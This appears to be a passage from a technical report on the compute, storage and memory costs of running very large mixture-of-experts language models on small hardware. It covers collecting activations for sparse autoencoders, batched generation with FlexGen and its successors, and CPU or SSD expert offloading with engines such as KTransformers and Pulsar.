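The model's published dimensions give a similar estimate. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, lists 61 layers, 7,168 activations per token in each layer, and about 32 billion active parameters per token. At two operations per active parameter, each token takes 64 billion operations. Goodfire's 1,750 tokens per second per GPU therefore correspond to 112 trillion operations per second, about two-thirds of the speed fpwap reached with a 70-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090. At fpwap's speed,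 the run would take 13 days. A mixture of experts might reach only a quarter of that speed, and the run would then take 52 days. Goodfire doesn't identify its GPUs or the layer it saved, so its rate is only a rough guide to what a consumer card could do.

Loading the weights takes little time by comparison. Each layer takes up almost 9 GB, and loading all 61 once at lmprobe's rate takes about 15 minutes. Moonshot AI trained the MoE parts of the model to work in INT4, so the 4-bit weights are the original model and not a lossy copy. One layer's experts would take up 34 GB in bf16, more than a 32 GB card holds, so the program has to keep the weights in 4 bits on the GPU or unpack a few experts at a time.

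Stopping at the chosen layer saves far more time here than it does for a probe. If that is layer 30, collection takes about 10 days instead of 20.

Dborin measured 11,100 tokens per second for an offloading server running DeepSeek V4 Flash on one GH200. At that speed, processing 3 billion tokens would take about three days and cost $75 at the spot price of $1 an hour. V4 Flash is only about a third the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, though.

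Renting the hardware for Goodfire's run would not be very expensive either. At $3 per GPU-hour, for example, the 480 GPU-hours would cost about $1,400. The bigger obstacles for a small group are modifying the inference server and getting several eight-GPU nodes at the same time.

### Shards and storage

For 3 billion tokens at 7,168 numbers of two bytes each, the intermediate results of the layer-by-layer schedule take up 43 TB, a quantity that few small groups can store. Splitting the text into shards saves space but adds passes over the weights:

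T = *N* / *r* + (*N* / *S*) × *L*

Here *N* is the total number of tokens, *r* the tokens processed per second, *S* the tokens per shard, and *L* the loading time of one pass. The table uses 1,750 tokens per second and 15 minutes of loading per pass, with all 61 layers.

| Tokens per shard | Space for intermediate results | Passes over the weights | Loading time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
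| 3 billion | 43 TB | 1 | 15 minutes | 20 days |
| 300 million | 4.3 TB | 10 | 2.5 hours | 20 days |
| 30 million | 430 GB | 100 | 25 hours | 21 days |
| 7 million | 100 GB | 430 | 4.5 days | 24 days |
| 1.6 million | 23 GB | 1,900 | 20 days | 39 days |

Shards of 7 million tokens are a good choice because their activations take up 100 GB, which fits in the CPU memory of a desktop with 128 GB. The GPU takes about a minute to run a shard through one layer, and reading the next layer from disk takes 15 seconds, so a program that loads the next layer while the GPU runs the current one can avoid nearly all of the waiting. The total is then close to 20 days again.

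Larger shards have to go on an SSD. Reading and rewriting the activations over 61 layers moves 5.2 petabytes, whatever the shard size, which would take 12 days on a drive that sustains 5 GB/s. The program can transfer the data while it computes, but 2.6 petabytes of the traffic is writes, about twice the total that makers of 2 TB consumer drives typically guarantee.

The saved activations of the chosen layer take up a separate 43 TB, or 33 TB with Goodfire's compression. The researcher can avoid storing them all by training the SAE on each shard and then deleting that shard, but training a second SAE with different settings would require repeating the whole run.

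### How many different activations an SAE needs

An SAE normally trains on each activation once. Koriagin and colleagues tested whether it could train on a smaller set many times instead. They trained SAEs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with up to 1.28 billion training examples in total, and varied the share that were distinct from all of them down to one in 128. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

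Explained variance rose quickly with the number of distinct activations and then levelled off. The number needed to come within 0.005 of the best score roughly doubled each time the number of features doubled, at about 1,200 distinct activations per feature. The table applies the results at the largest budget to the dimensions of Kimi K2 Thinking, at 1,750 tokens per second.

| Features in the SAE | Different activations needed (Llama 3.1 8B) | Storage at Kimi K2 Thinking's width | Arithmetic on one GPU, all layers |
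|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 290 GB | 3 hours |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 570 GB | 6 hours |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 1.1 TB | 13 hours |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 2.3 TB | 25 hours |

Based on these figures, a run of 50 million tokens takes about eight hours on one GPU, or four if it stops at the middle layer. Goodfire considers a token count in this range sufficient for smaller models. The program would need eight shards, so without reading ahead, the loading would add two hours to the eight-hour run.

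Training the SAE on the stored activations is also feasible. An SAE with 128,000 features at this width has about 1.9 billion weights, and training it on 1.28 billion examples would take roughly a day at the RTX 5090's speed. In 32-bit numbers, the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages take about 30 GB, which nearly fills a 32 GB card, so 64,000 features would be a better fit.

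It is uncertain whether the ratio of 1,200 holds for a much larger model. The largest model Koriagin and colleagues tested had 8 billion parameters, and they ran each setting once. Tightening the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.0025 doubled the number of activations needed for three of the four SAE sizes. If Goodfire is right that bigger models represent more concepts, the SAE would need more features and therefore more data. At the same ratio, a million features would need about 1.2 billion different activations, which would take eight days of arithmetic.

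### What too little data loses

Explained variance is an average over all tokens, so common features dominate it. An SAE can score well and still miss rare features or learn unstable ones.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. With at least 25 million tokens, the reconstructed activations preserved the model's next-token predictions almost as well as the reference SAEs' did. Results on tests of how easily one feature could detect a given concept also barely changed, but the features themselves did. Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the 500-million-token SAE and counted the pair as a strict match if the encoder directions and the decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7. The table shows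 the results on Gemma 2 2B for ReLU SAEs, which penalize the total activation of their features, and BatchTopK SAEs, which keep a fixed average number of features active per token.

| Training tokens | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

In one weakly matched pair, the small SAE's feature responded to the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its counterpart in the better-trained SAE responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. A researcher who drew conclusions from the first feature would be describing something the better-trained SAE doesn't contain.

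These percentages exaggerate the effect of data, because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features. Even two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens would not match completely. Training length may also have contributed to the mismatch. The paper says the number of training steps stayed fixed, but also that each activation was used once with the same batch size, and these can't both be true when the amount of data varies. If the small runs had fewer steps, some of the mismatch comes from too little training.

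In another way, the study may understate the problem for someone with an offloaded model. Ghosh and colleagues processed 500 million tokens and kept a random 1% of the activations, so their sample of 5 million came from many documents. Processing 500 million tokens with Kimi K2 Thinking on one GPU would take over three days. A researcher who processes only 5 million tokens and keeps every activation samples a hundredth as much text, and many activations from neighbouring tokens will be nearly identical.

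Some researchers still use small training sets. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs on five million WikiText activations for models as large as Llama 3.1 70B. The SAE for that model has 32,768 features, so it gets about 150 activations per feature, an eighth of the ratio that Koriagin and colleagues found.

### What a small group can still do

Using an SAE that someone else has trained takes the least compute. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, but the largest of these models has only 35 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, like DeepSeek-V3. With offloading, a researcher can run several thousand prompts through R1 up to the SAE's layer in one pass and see which features are active. Goodfire also published databases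 of the text that most strongly activates each feature, so a researcher can look up a feature without running the model. An SAE only describes the layer it was trained on, though, and the researcher should check how well it reconstructs activations on the text under study.

A group that needs an SAE for another model can train a smaller one on less data. An SAE with 32,000 features and 40 million activations takes a night or two to produce and should be enough for reconstruction and probably for detecting common concepts. Claims about individual features need a further check. The group can train a second SAE on the same stored activations from a different random start, then interpret only the features that appear in both. This requires no more passes through the large model.

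The third option is to train on a narrow domain. Goodfire trained one of its R1 SAEs on a general set of reasoning text and the other only on mathematical reasoning. Restricting the domain doesn't seem to reduce the number of activations an SAE of a given size needs. In Koriagin and colleagues' tests with 32,000 features, results for Python code levelled off at 40 million activations, the same as for web text, and results for mathematical text at 80 million (they narrowly missed the cutoff at 40 million). The advantage is that the domain's features appear more often. A feature active on one token in ten million of web text might be active on one in a hundred thousand of mathematical text, so 40 million tokens would contain 400 examples instead of four. The resulting SAE will be of little use for studying other kinds of text.

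An SAE for a reasoning model should be trained on text that includes the model's own reasoning, because Goodfire found that R1's features were distributed very differently in the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer. A small group can use published reasoning text, such as the set Goodfire released with its SAEs, instead of generating its own.

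## Generating text in large batches with FlexGen

Benchmarks and studies of behavior need the model to generate answers. Each token of an answer needs its own pass over the weights, but one pass can produce the next token for many answers at once. Sheng and colleagues showed in 2023 how much this increases throughput when a model doesn't fit in GPU memory. Their system, FlexGen, is now outdated. It runs Meta's OPT models, and its project page still lists other model families as future work. But newer engines that generate text in large batches with offloaded weights face the same trade-off between total throughput and the time each answer takes.

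### One layer, eight batches

Sheng and colleagues rented a machine with a 16 GB Nvidia T4 GPU, 208 GB of CPU memory and a 1.5 TB SSD that read about 2 GB/s. Without compression, OPT-175B doesn't fit in the CPU memory, so part of it had to stay on the SSD.

Earlier offloading systems, such as Accelerate and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, finish one batch before they start the next, so they reload all 96 layers of OPT-175B for every token of every batch. They also keep the KV cache on the GPU. A 512-token prompt needs about 2.4 GB of cache, and on the T4 these systems could handle only one or two prompts at a time.

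FlexGen applies the layer-by-layer schedule to each step of decoding. It groups several batches into a block, for example eight batches of 32 prompts, and runs all eight through a layer before loading the next layer. It moves each batch's activations and cache off the GPU to make room for the next batch. After the last layer, all 256 sequences have one more token, and FlexGen starts again at the first layer. The block can't cover a whole dataset, because the cache for every unfinished sequence must stay in CPU memory or on disk.

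While the GPU computes, FlexGen loads the next layer's weights, saves the previous batch's results and fetches the next batch's cache. Without this overlap, throughput on OPT-175B fell from 0.69 tokens per second to 0.59. With one batch per block instead of eight, throughput fell to 0.27, so reusing each loaded layer across batches mattered much more than the overlap.

Sheng and colleagues proved that the block schedule moves at most about twice as much data as the best possible one. A better schedule keeps sequences at different stages of their answers, so short caches balance long ones and more sequences fit in the same memory. They didn't implement it because it would scatter the cache across memory. FlexGen instead reserves one continuous space for the whole cache before a block starts, so the researcher has to set the maximum answer length in advance.

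### Choosing where to put everything

FlexGen has to place the weights, the activations and the cache, and each can go on the GPU, in CPU memory or on disk. A plan is therefore nine percentages, plus the batch size and the number of batches in a block. Sheng and colleagues estimate the time to run a block through one layer as

time per layer = max(CPU-to-GPU copying, GPU-to-CPU copying, disk reading, disk writing, arithmetic)

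This assumes that all five activities overlap perfectly. Each copying time rises in proportion to the percentages, which makes the search a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The program minimizes the time per sequence, subject to the memory limits of the GPU, the CPU and the disk. FlexGen tries a few block sizes, solves the program for each and keeps the best result.

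For OPT-175B, the fastest plan put half the weights in CPU memory and half on disk, the activations in CPU memory and the entire cache on disk. Each decode step reads about 1.7 GB of weights and 6.6 GB of cache from disk per layer. At 2 GB/s, this takes about four seconds per layer, or nearly seven minutes for all 96 layers. At the measured decode speed, a step takes only about five minutes, partly because the operating system keeps recently read data in spare CPU memory.

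The optimizer's plans sometimes ran out of memory, and Sheng and colleagues say that manual tuning often found better plans. According to their project page, the released package doesn't include the optimizer, so users try different percentages by hand.

FlexGen can also compute attention on the CPU when the cache is in CPU memory, so only the much smaller activations cross the link. This nearly doubled throughput on OPT-30B, from 4.0 to 7.3 tokens per second. It barely helped OPT-175B, where the disk was the bottleneck.

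### What each answer waits for

Sheng and colleagues tested every system with 512-token prompts, generating 32 new tokens for each. On OPT-175B, Accelerate and DeepSpeed both produced about 0.01 tokens per second, while FlexGen produced 0.69 with 256 sequences. FlexGen's 4-bit compression makes the computation inexact, but with it everything fit in CPU memory and throughput rose to 1.12 tokens per second with 144 sequences. Sheng and colleagues used dummy weights in the speed tests and extrapolated some of the slowest results from runs with fewer tokens. Neither should matter much for a model like OPT, which does the same arithmetic for every token.

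Throughput counts tokens across all sequences, so at 0.69 tokens per second over 256 sequences, each sequence receives a token about every six minutes on average. This average includes prompt processing, which takes over half an hour before any answer begins. The table shows how the wait grows with the number of sequences when compression is off.

| Sequences generated together | Tokens per second | Wait for the 32-token answers | Machine time per answer |
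|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 43 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 32 | 0.25 | 67 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| 64 | 0.42 | 81 minutes | 76 seconds |
| 128 | 0.57 | 2 hours | 56 seconds |
| 256 | 0.69 | 3.3 hours | 47 seconds |

Increasing the batch from 2 sequences to 32 produces 16 times as many answers and takes about 60% longer. Increasing it from 128 to 256 takes 66% longer and raises throughput by only 20%.

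The gains shrink because the cache has to be moved as well as the weights. With 256 sequences, the cache is about 600 GB, nearly twice the size of the model. In a test with overlap turned off, decoding spent 7,046 seconds reading the cache, 3,047 reading weights and 1,498 computing. A larger block spreads the weight reads over more sequences, but each sequence still needs its own cache at every step. Reading the cache takes about 0.9 seconds per token at any block size, so decoding on that disk could not go much faster than one token per second.

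For this reason, CPU memory and disk speed can matter more than the GPU. On a machine with a faster 24 GB RTX 3090 but only 125 GB of CPU memory, FlexGen ran OPT-175B at 0.38 tokens per second, little more than half the T4 machine's speed. With an SSD that read 0.5 GB/s, the T4 machine's speed dropped to 0.30 tokens per second.

### Seven HELM tasks in 21 hours

Sheng and colleagues also used FlexGen to evaluate OPT-IML-30B, a version of OPT-30B trained to follow instructions, on seven tasks from HELM, a large collection of language model benchmarks. The evaluation took 21 hours on the T4 machine, including downloading the data and computing the scores.

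| Task | Prompt length (tokens) | Answer length (tokens) | Prompts | Time | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing facts (two subjects) | 256 | 8 | 2,880 | 65 minutes | 1.4 seconds |
| MMLU exam questions (two subjects) | 512 | 1 | 1,872 | 64 minutes | 2.1 seconds |
| Matching patterns | 256 | 50 | 1,584 | 118 minutes | 4.5 seconds |
| Simple reasoning in plain English | 512 | 20 | 1,584 | 100 minutes | 3.8 seconds |
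| Summarizing news articles | 1,984 | 64 | 1,568 | 15 hours | 35 seconds |

These tasks suit batching about as well as any generation task can, because the nearly 9,500 prompts are all written in advance and no answer is longer than 64 tokens. Each MMLU answer is a single token, which prefill produces, so those questions need no decoding. A researcher could have run them layer by layer, like a probing dataset.

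Summarization has the longest prompts and answers, and it took 72% of the total time with only 17% of the prompts. Each sequence needs about 2.8 GB of cache on this model, almost four times as much as one with a 512-token prompt and a 32-token answer, so FlexGen can process fewer sequences in each pass. FlexGen also pads every prompt to the same length, so about a fifth of the tokens it processed for this task were padding.

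### Larger batches for mixtures of experts

Park, Jo and Egger (2023), in *Improving Throughput-oriented Generative Inference with CPUs*, found that weight transfers dominated FlexGen's running time on a desktop with an 11 GB RTX 2080 Ti. The difference from the cache-heavy OPT-175B run seems to come from their smaller test, which used OPT-30B with at most 30 sequences. With so few sequences, the cache is small and each loaded layer is used for little computation.

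They had the CPU compute attention and some of the rest of each layer while the remaining weights moved to the GPU. This cut the total time for a single sequence from 150 seconds to 97. With 20 or 30 sequences, it was slightly slower than FlexGen's better setting because the CPU could not keep up and competed with the transfers for memory bandwidth. CPU computation therefore helps most when the batch is small.

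Mixtures of experts caused a bigger problem for FlexGen's schedule. FlexGen sends each batch through a whole layer at once, but the router splits the batch among many experts. In *MoE-Gen*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2025) reproduced the schedule on DeepSeek-V2, a 236-billion-parameter model, with a 24 GB GPU and 512 GB of CPU memory. During decoding, an expert received 0.3 tokens per batch on average, and the system produced one token per second. By their measurements, an expert needs over 2,000 tokens to keep the GPU busy while the next expert's weights arrive.

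MoE-Gen runs attention on small batches, because attention needs a lot of GPU memory, and collects the results in CPU memory. It then sends all the collected tokens through the experts together, loading each expert once. The average expert received 75 tokens, and decoding speed rose to 31 tokens per second. The GPU still ran at less than half its capacity.

In *BatchGen*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to clusters and to larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. They also tested it on one 24 GB GPU with 1 TB of CPU memory, where it finished the 8,500 questions of GSM8K in 41.3 hours. The other systems they tried, including their copy of FlexGen's strategy, either ran out of memory or would have taken over 1,000 hours.

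This is a large improvement in throughput, to about 15 tokens per second, but each answer is still slow to generate. Xu and colleagues mention a batch size of 6,000 in these single-GPU tests. If they used that batch size for DeepSeek-R1, each answer received a token about every seven minutes, no faster than in FlexGen's run.

Getting a usable GSM8K score would also take longer than 41 hours. The run allowed 256 tokens per answer, and the same limit lowered a much smaller model's score by over 40 points in Verma's test. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its score would probably drop at least as much. A limit of 1,024 tokens would take at least four times as long, or about a week.

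Two other papers continue this line of work. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads offloaded models of 284 to 753 billion parameters over several GPUs and reports 1.9 to 15.5 times the throughput of earlier systems. *FlexEE* (2026) builds on FlexGen's code and lets the model stop at an earlier layer for some tokens, for a gain of at most 18% on two small Llama 2 models.

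### Long reasoning and agents

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, which increases both the number of passes and the size of the cache. In OPT-175B, every token adds 4.7 MB to the cache. Suppose a model with the same dimensions writes 10,000-token answers to 512-token prompts on the T4 machine. Each finished sequence has 50 GB of cache, so the SSD can hold about 27 of them along with its share of the weights. At 2 GB/s, each step takes about seven minutes, and the 27 answers take 50 days. The HELM tasks had 350 times as many prompts and took less than a day.

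Newer models need much less cache per token. According to Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's cache for a 2,000-token sequence takes up 144 MB, or about 70 KB per token. At that size, the memory that holds 6,000 sequences of 768 tokens could hold about 440 sequences of 10,500 tokens. But a smaller cache doesn't reduce the number of dependent passes. On a server that can load the whole model from CPU memory in 15 seconds, 10,000 passes take at least 42 hours, whether the researcher wants one answer or 440. A researcher with a fixed list of several hundred questions might accept that, but each correction to the prompt would take another two days or more.

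Answer lengths also vary, and the longest answer sets the number of passes. In a production sample of DeepSeek-R1 outputs, Xu and colleagues found that the longest answer was 9.2 times as long as the 95th percentile. At that ratio, if 95% of a batch finishes within 4,000 tokens, the longest answer could run to about 37,000, and the last 33,000 passes would serve at most 5% of the sequences. BatchGen replaces finished sequences with new prompts, which keeps the passes full until the prompts run out. Stopping long answers early saves more time but can bias the results, because the hardest questions may produce the longest answers.

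Tool-using agents are worse suited to large batches. An agent has to read the result of each command before it decides what to do next, so most of its input doesn't exist when the run starts. An agent that takes 40 steps and writes 250 tokens at each needs 10,000 passes through the model, each of which depends on the one before, plus any that process the tool results. At FlexGen's pace on OPT-175B, those 10,000 passes would take six weeks. A researcher can run hundreds of agents in the same batch, but each would still take six weeks.

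The agents in a batch also finish their commands at different times, since one command may take a second and another ten minutes. The program then has to make the whole batch wait or run passes for only some of the agents. Login sessions, network connections and anything else outside the model with a time limit may expire between two tokens. So an agent could behave differently than it would at normal speed, even if offloading doesn't change the activations for the same input.

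## Generating one answer at a time with experts in CPU memory or on disk

Batching raises total throughput, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to read one long reasoning trace or watch one agent work. A machine with one or two GPUs can generate a single answer from a mixture-of-experts model at a useful speed, because each new token uses only a few percent of the weights. The machine must still store the rest of the weights, and by late 2026 storing them had become the expensive part.

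### The weights one token needs

Each token uses eight of the 256 routed experts in each of DeepSeek-V3's 58 MoE layers. These hold 20.4 billion weights (8 × 58 × 44 million), or 3% of the 654 billion in all the routed experts. Every token also uses all of the model's other 17 billion weights, which are mostly in attention, the shared experts and the first three layers.

An engine that keeps those 17 billion weights on the GPU and fetches only the chosen experts moves about a thirty-second as much data per token as one that reloads everything. At lmprobe's disk speed, this would cut the time for a 512-token answer from six and a half days to about five hours.

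If the experts are in CPU memory, the CPU can compute them there instead of copying them to the GPU. Chen and colleagues compare the two options on a server with two CPUs, where the PCIe 4.0 link carries 32 GB/s and the CPUs read their own memory at about 440 GB/s. In bf16, the experts for one token take up 41 GB. Copying them over the link takes 1.3 seconds, which limits decoding to 0.8 tokens per second. The CPUs can read them in 0.09 seconds, which raises the limit to about 11 tokens per second.

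### How KTransformers divides a layer

For each new token, the GPU computes attention, and the router picks the eight experts. The GPU sends the token's activations (14 KB) to the CPUs, which compute the chosen experts while the GPU computes the shared expert. The engine adds the two results and moves on to the next layer. In total, less than 2 MB crosses the link per token.

KTransformers uses separate CPU code for prefill and decode. This helps most in prefill, where the AMX code ran up to 10.8 times as fast as the AVX-512 code. In decode, using AVX-512 for experts with few tokens made the engine up to 1.2 times as fast as using AMX throughout.

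KTransformers also reduces delays in starting GPU operations and reading memory. Fiddler, an earlier engine that also computes experts on the CPU, started over 7,000 GPU operations per token, and starting them took up 73% of the GPU's running time. KTransformers instead records the whole decode step once, as a CUDA graph, and then replays it. On the test server, each CPU reads its own memory at 220 GB/s but the other CPU's at only 125 GB/s. KTransformers therefore splits every expert in two and stores each half in the memory of the CPU that will compute it, which made decoding up to 1.63 times as fast.

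Chen and colleagues' server had two Intel Xeon Platinum 8452Y processors with 1 TB of memory each. With a 40 GB A100 and the weights in bf16, the earlier approach decoded DeepSeek-V3 at 4.68 tokens per second and KTransformers at 5.87. Deferring experts makes KTransformers a third faster but, as explained earlier, changes the activations. The paper's largest decoding speedup, 4.09 times, is over Fiddler. The 25% speedup on DeepSeek-V3, the biggest model, better represents the gain over the best existing software.

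### Twenty tokens per second with the original weights

In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU–GPU Hybrid Design* (OSDI 2026), Wang, Hou and colleagues aimed to match the speed of a commercial service. They ran DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, on a machine with two AMD EPYC 9355 processors, 1.15 TB of memory and two RTX 5090 GPUs.

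| Engine and weight format | Machine | CPU memory | Tokens per second, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier approach, bf16 | Two Xeons, one A100 | 2 TB | 4.68 |
| KTransformers, bf16 | Two Xeons, one A100 | 2 TB | 5.87 |
| KTransformers, INT4 | Two Xeons, one RTX 4080 | 2 TB | about 16 |
| KTransformers, INT4 | Two EPYCs, two RTX 5090s | 1.15 TB | 22 |
| Wang and colleagues, INT4 | Two EPYCs, two RTX 5090s | 1.15 TB | 28 |
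| Wang and colleagues, FP8 | Two EPYCs, two RTX 5090s | 1.15 TB | 21.5 |

The machine accounts for part of the improvement. The EPYC processors can in theory read 1,228 GB/s over 24 memory channels, and KTransformers ran faster on this machine than on its developers' server. The new software added another 25%.

For research, the FP8 result is the most important, because FP8 is the format DeepSeek published the weights in. CPUs have no FP8 arithmetic, so KTransformers expands the weights to bf16 in advance, which doubles both the memory it needs and the data it reads per token. Wang and colleagues instead expand each weight only when it is needed. They also changed how the CPU applies the scale factor that each block of FP8 weights shares. Their first version multiplied every weight by its factor. The faster version adds up the products of weights and inputs for a block of 128 weights and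 multiplies the sum by the factor once, which raised the rate at which the CPUs read weights from 678 to 947 GB/s.

The outputs seem close to the official model's but not identical. Wang and colleagues' four benchmark scores for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 were all lower than the published ones, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. They attribute this to small differences in generation settings, which is plausible. Running the same questions with the same settings on GPUs would have tested that explanation.

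For long prompts, the system uses weight streaming instead of the CPUs. One thread copies experts to the GPU while another computes with those that have arrived, and a third frees the memory of those no longer needed. One RTX 5090 processes up to 1,200 tokens per second this way, so a 32,000-token prompt takes just under 30 seconds. Copying all the experts takes at least ten seconds even for a short prompt, so the system leaves prompts of up to 4,000 tokens to the CPUs.

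At the same rate of 1,200 tokens per second, processing 20,000 prompts of 256 tokens for probing takes 71 minutes. This is within the range of 54 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes estimated in the section on reading activations.

### Several answers at once

An engine that reads 3% of the experts for one token has to read more for several. Suppose *B* answers are in progress and their tokens choose experts independently, with every expert equally likely. One token misses a given expert with probability 1 − 8/256, so all *B* tokens miss it with probability (1 − 8/256)^*B*. The share of experts that at least one token needs is

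share = 1 − (1 − 8/256)^*B*

The table applies this to DeepSeek-V3's routed experts in FP8.

| Answers in progress | Share of experts needed | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 20 GB | 20 GB |
| 6 | 17% | 113 GB | 19 GB |
| 32 | 64% | 417 GB | 13 GB |
| 128 | 98% | 643 GB | 5 GB |

With six answers at once, the tokens rarely share an expert, so the CPUs read nearly six times as much per step and each answer slows down accordingly. By 128 answers, the engine reads almost the whole model at every step, as it would for a model without experts. Answers on similar topics probably share more experts than the formula predicts.

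The measurements fit this pattern. When Wang and colleagues generated six answers at once, total throughput was 1.61 times that of a single answer, so each answer slowed from 21.5 to about 5.8 tokens per second. Shared experts explain very little of the extra throughput. Most of it probably comes from having the GPU compute attention for half the answers while the CPUs compute experts for the other half.

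Adding GPUs helps if they hold some of the experts. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) reports that going from one GPU to eight raised throughput by only 26% for a single answer, but by 264% for eight answers at once, each generated at nearly 20 tokens per second. However, a machine with eight 48 GB cards is not small hardware.

Batches of thousands become efficient again, but for DeepSeek-R1 they have so far been slower than the fastest engine that generates one answer at a time. Xu and colleagues reached 15 tokens per second across a whole batch, which is less than Wang and colleagues' machine produces for a single answer. The machines differ, so this isn't a fair test of the two methods, but it does show that a researcher with enough fast CPU memory may not need large batches.

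### Reading experts from an SSD

Pulsar, released in 2026, reads experts from an SSD as tokens need them, like the DeepSeek V4 Flash port described earlier. It keeps the attention weights, the router, the shared experts and a cache of recently used experts in memory. In *Tried running Kimi K3 2.8T on a single DGX Spark*, Morishige tested Pulsar with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. The test machine was a desktop built around Nvidia's GB10 chip, with 121 GiB of usable memory and an SSD that read up to 11.1 GB/s.

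| Model | File size | Bits per weight | Expert reads served from memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 211 GB | 2.3 | 84% | 2.12 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 GB | 2.8 | 81% | 2.07 |
| GLM-5.2 | 434 GB | 4.7 | 73% | 1.13 |
| Kimi K3 | 635 GB | 1.8 | 37% | 0.70 |

The speed depends mostly on how many expert reads the cache can serve. The engine was barely slower with the 262 GB file than with the 211 GB one, because the most frequently used experts still fit in the 80 GB cache. With the 434 GB file, those experts no longer fit, and the speed fell by 45%.

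All four files are heavily compressed, and Morishige found the text from Kimi K3 somewhat thin at 1.8 bits per weight. Pulsar's developer had never benchmarked that model, and the engine rejected the file until Morishige changed a line of the engine's code. Studying a model this way means studying a rough approximation of it in an engine with little testing.

Larger files give better accuracy but take longer to read. DeepSeek-V3 in its original FP8 uses 20 GB of experts per token. Reading them from an SSD at 11.1 GB/s takes 1.8 seconds, so a 512-token answer takes about 16 minutes without a cache.

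Prompts are a bigger problem. With Kimi K3, Pulsar took 39 seconds to read a prompt of 23 tokens. At that rate, a 2,000-token document would take almost an hour. A prompt that long uses most of the experts, so an engine could instead read the whole file once and run the entire prompt through each expert. That would need about a minute of disk time.

### The energy cost of an SSD

Reading from an SSD takes more energy than reading from memory. *SSD Offloading for LLM Mixture-of-Experts Weights Considered Harmful in Energy Efficiency* (Kyung, Yun and Ahn, 2025) simulated a server with eight H100s per node. Keeping the experts on SSDs used 2.1 to 3.6 times as much energy per token as keeping them in CPU memory and, for DeepSeek-R1, 4.7 to 9.8 times as much as keeping them in GPU memory. Fetching the weights while the GPU is busy with other work hides the delay but doesn't reduce the energy.

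The ratio matters to a company that serves many users, but hardly at all to one researcher. Kyung and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from an SSD and passing it through GPU memory takes about 111 trillionths of a joule, so the 20 GB read for one DeepSeek-V3 token takes about 18 joules. A desktop that draws 150 watts uses about 275 joules in the 1.8 seconds that the read takes. At this speed, a faster disk or a better cache would therefore save more energy than a more efficient disk.

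### Models that reuse their experts

A cache only helps if successive tokens use the same experts, and how often they do varies a lot between models. In *Not All Models Suit Expert Offloading*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in 20 MoE models with 3 to 57 billion parameters, on text from 11 domains. For each short stretch of text, they found the fixed set of experts that best matched the ones the model used, and scored the match from 0 to 1. With stretches of 16 tokens, the most consistent models scored above 0.50 and the least consistent below 0.31.

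Part of the difference comes from model design. None of the models in the two most consistent groups have shared experts. In small models that Liang and colleagues trained to test one factor at a time, adding shared experts made the router's choices less consistent. Experts that specialize in a subject make the choices more consistent, because neighbouring tokens are usually about the same thing. For most models, Liang and colleagues recommend a cache that holds twice as many experts as a token uses. For DeepSeek-V3, that means 16 experts per layer, or 41 GB in total in FP8.

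DeepSeek-V3 may be a poor candidate for caching, since it has a shared expert in every MoE layer and two smaller DeepSeek models fell into the second-lowest group, though Liang and colleagues tested no model of its size. Morishige's figures are more encouraging for other giant models. With GLM-5.2, a cache equal to 18% of the largest file served 73% of the expert reads. Those figures probably come from short answers on a single topic, and an agent that moves between code, web pages and mathematics could find fewer of its experts in the cache. A cache affects speed but not output, so a researcher can test one by timing a few hundred tokens of the text they care about.

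### What the memory costs

These systems need very little GPU memory, but all except Pulsar need a lot of CPU memory. The KTransformers server had 2 TB. Wang and colleagues estimated that DDR5 costs about $3 per GB, which was reasonable until the memory shortage began in late 2025. The cheapest 64 GB DDR5-6000 kit cost $915 in October 2026, according to Engadget's *Here's how much RAM cost in 2020 vs. 2026* (2026), and a similar kit cost $899 in TechRadar's *Last-minute Cyber Monday RAM deals 2026* (2026). Both prices are about $14 per GB. Larger modules cost more per GB. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* gives a price of $3,399 for 128 GB in August, or $27 per GB.

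| Setup for a 671-billion-parameter model | CPU memory | At $3 per GB | At $14 per GB | At $27 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 weights | 512 GB | $1,500 | $7,200 | $13,800 |
| FP8 weights (Wang and colleagues' machine) | 1,152 GB | $3,500 | $16,100 | $31,100 |
| bf16 weights (KTransformers' machine) | 2,048 GB | $6,100 | $28,700 | $55,300 |

These figures are rough because the prices are for desktop memory. Server boards with 24 memory slots take registered modules, which don't work in ordinary desktops and may cost more or less. The processors, board and GPUs cost extra. TechRadar's *Corsair Vengeance 32GB DDR5-6000 RAM deal* cites analysts who expect prices to stay high until at least 2028.

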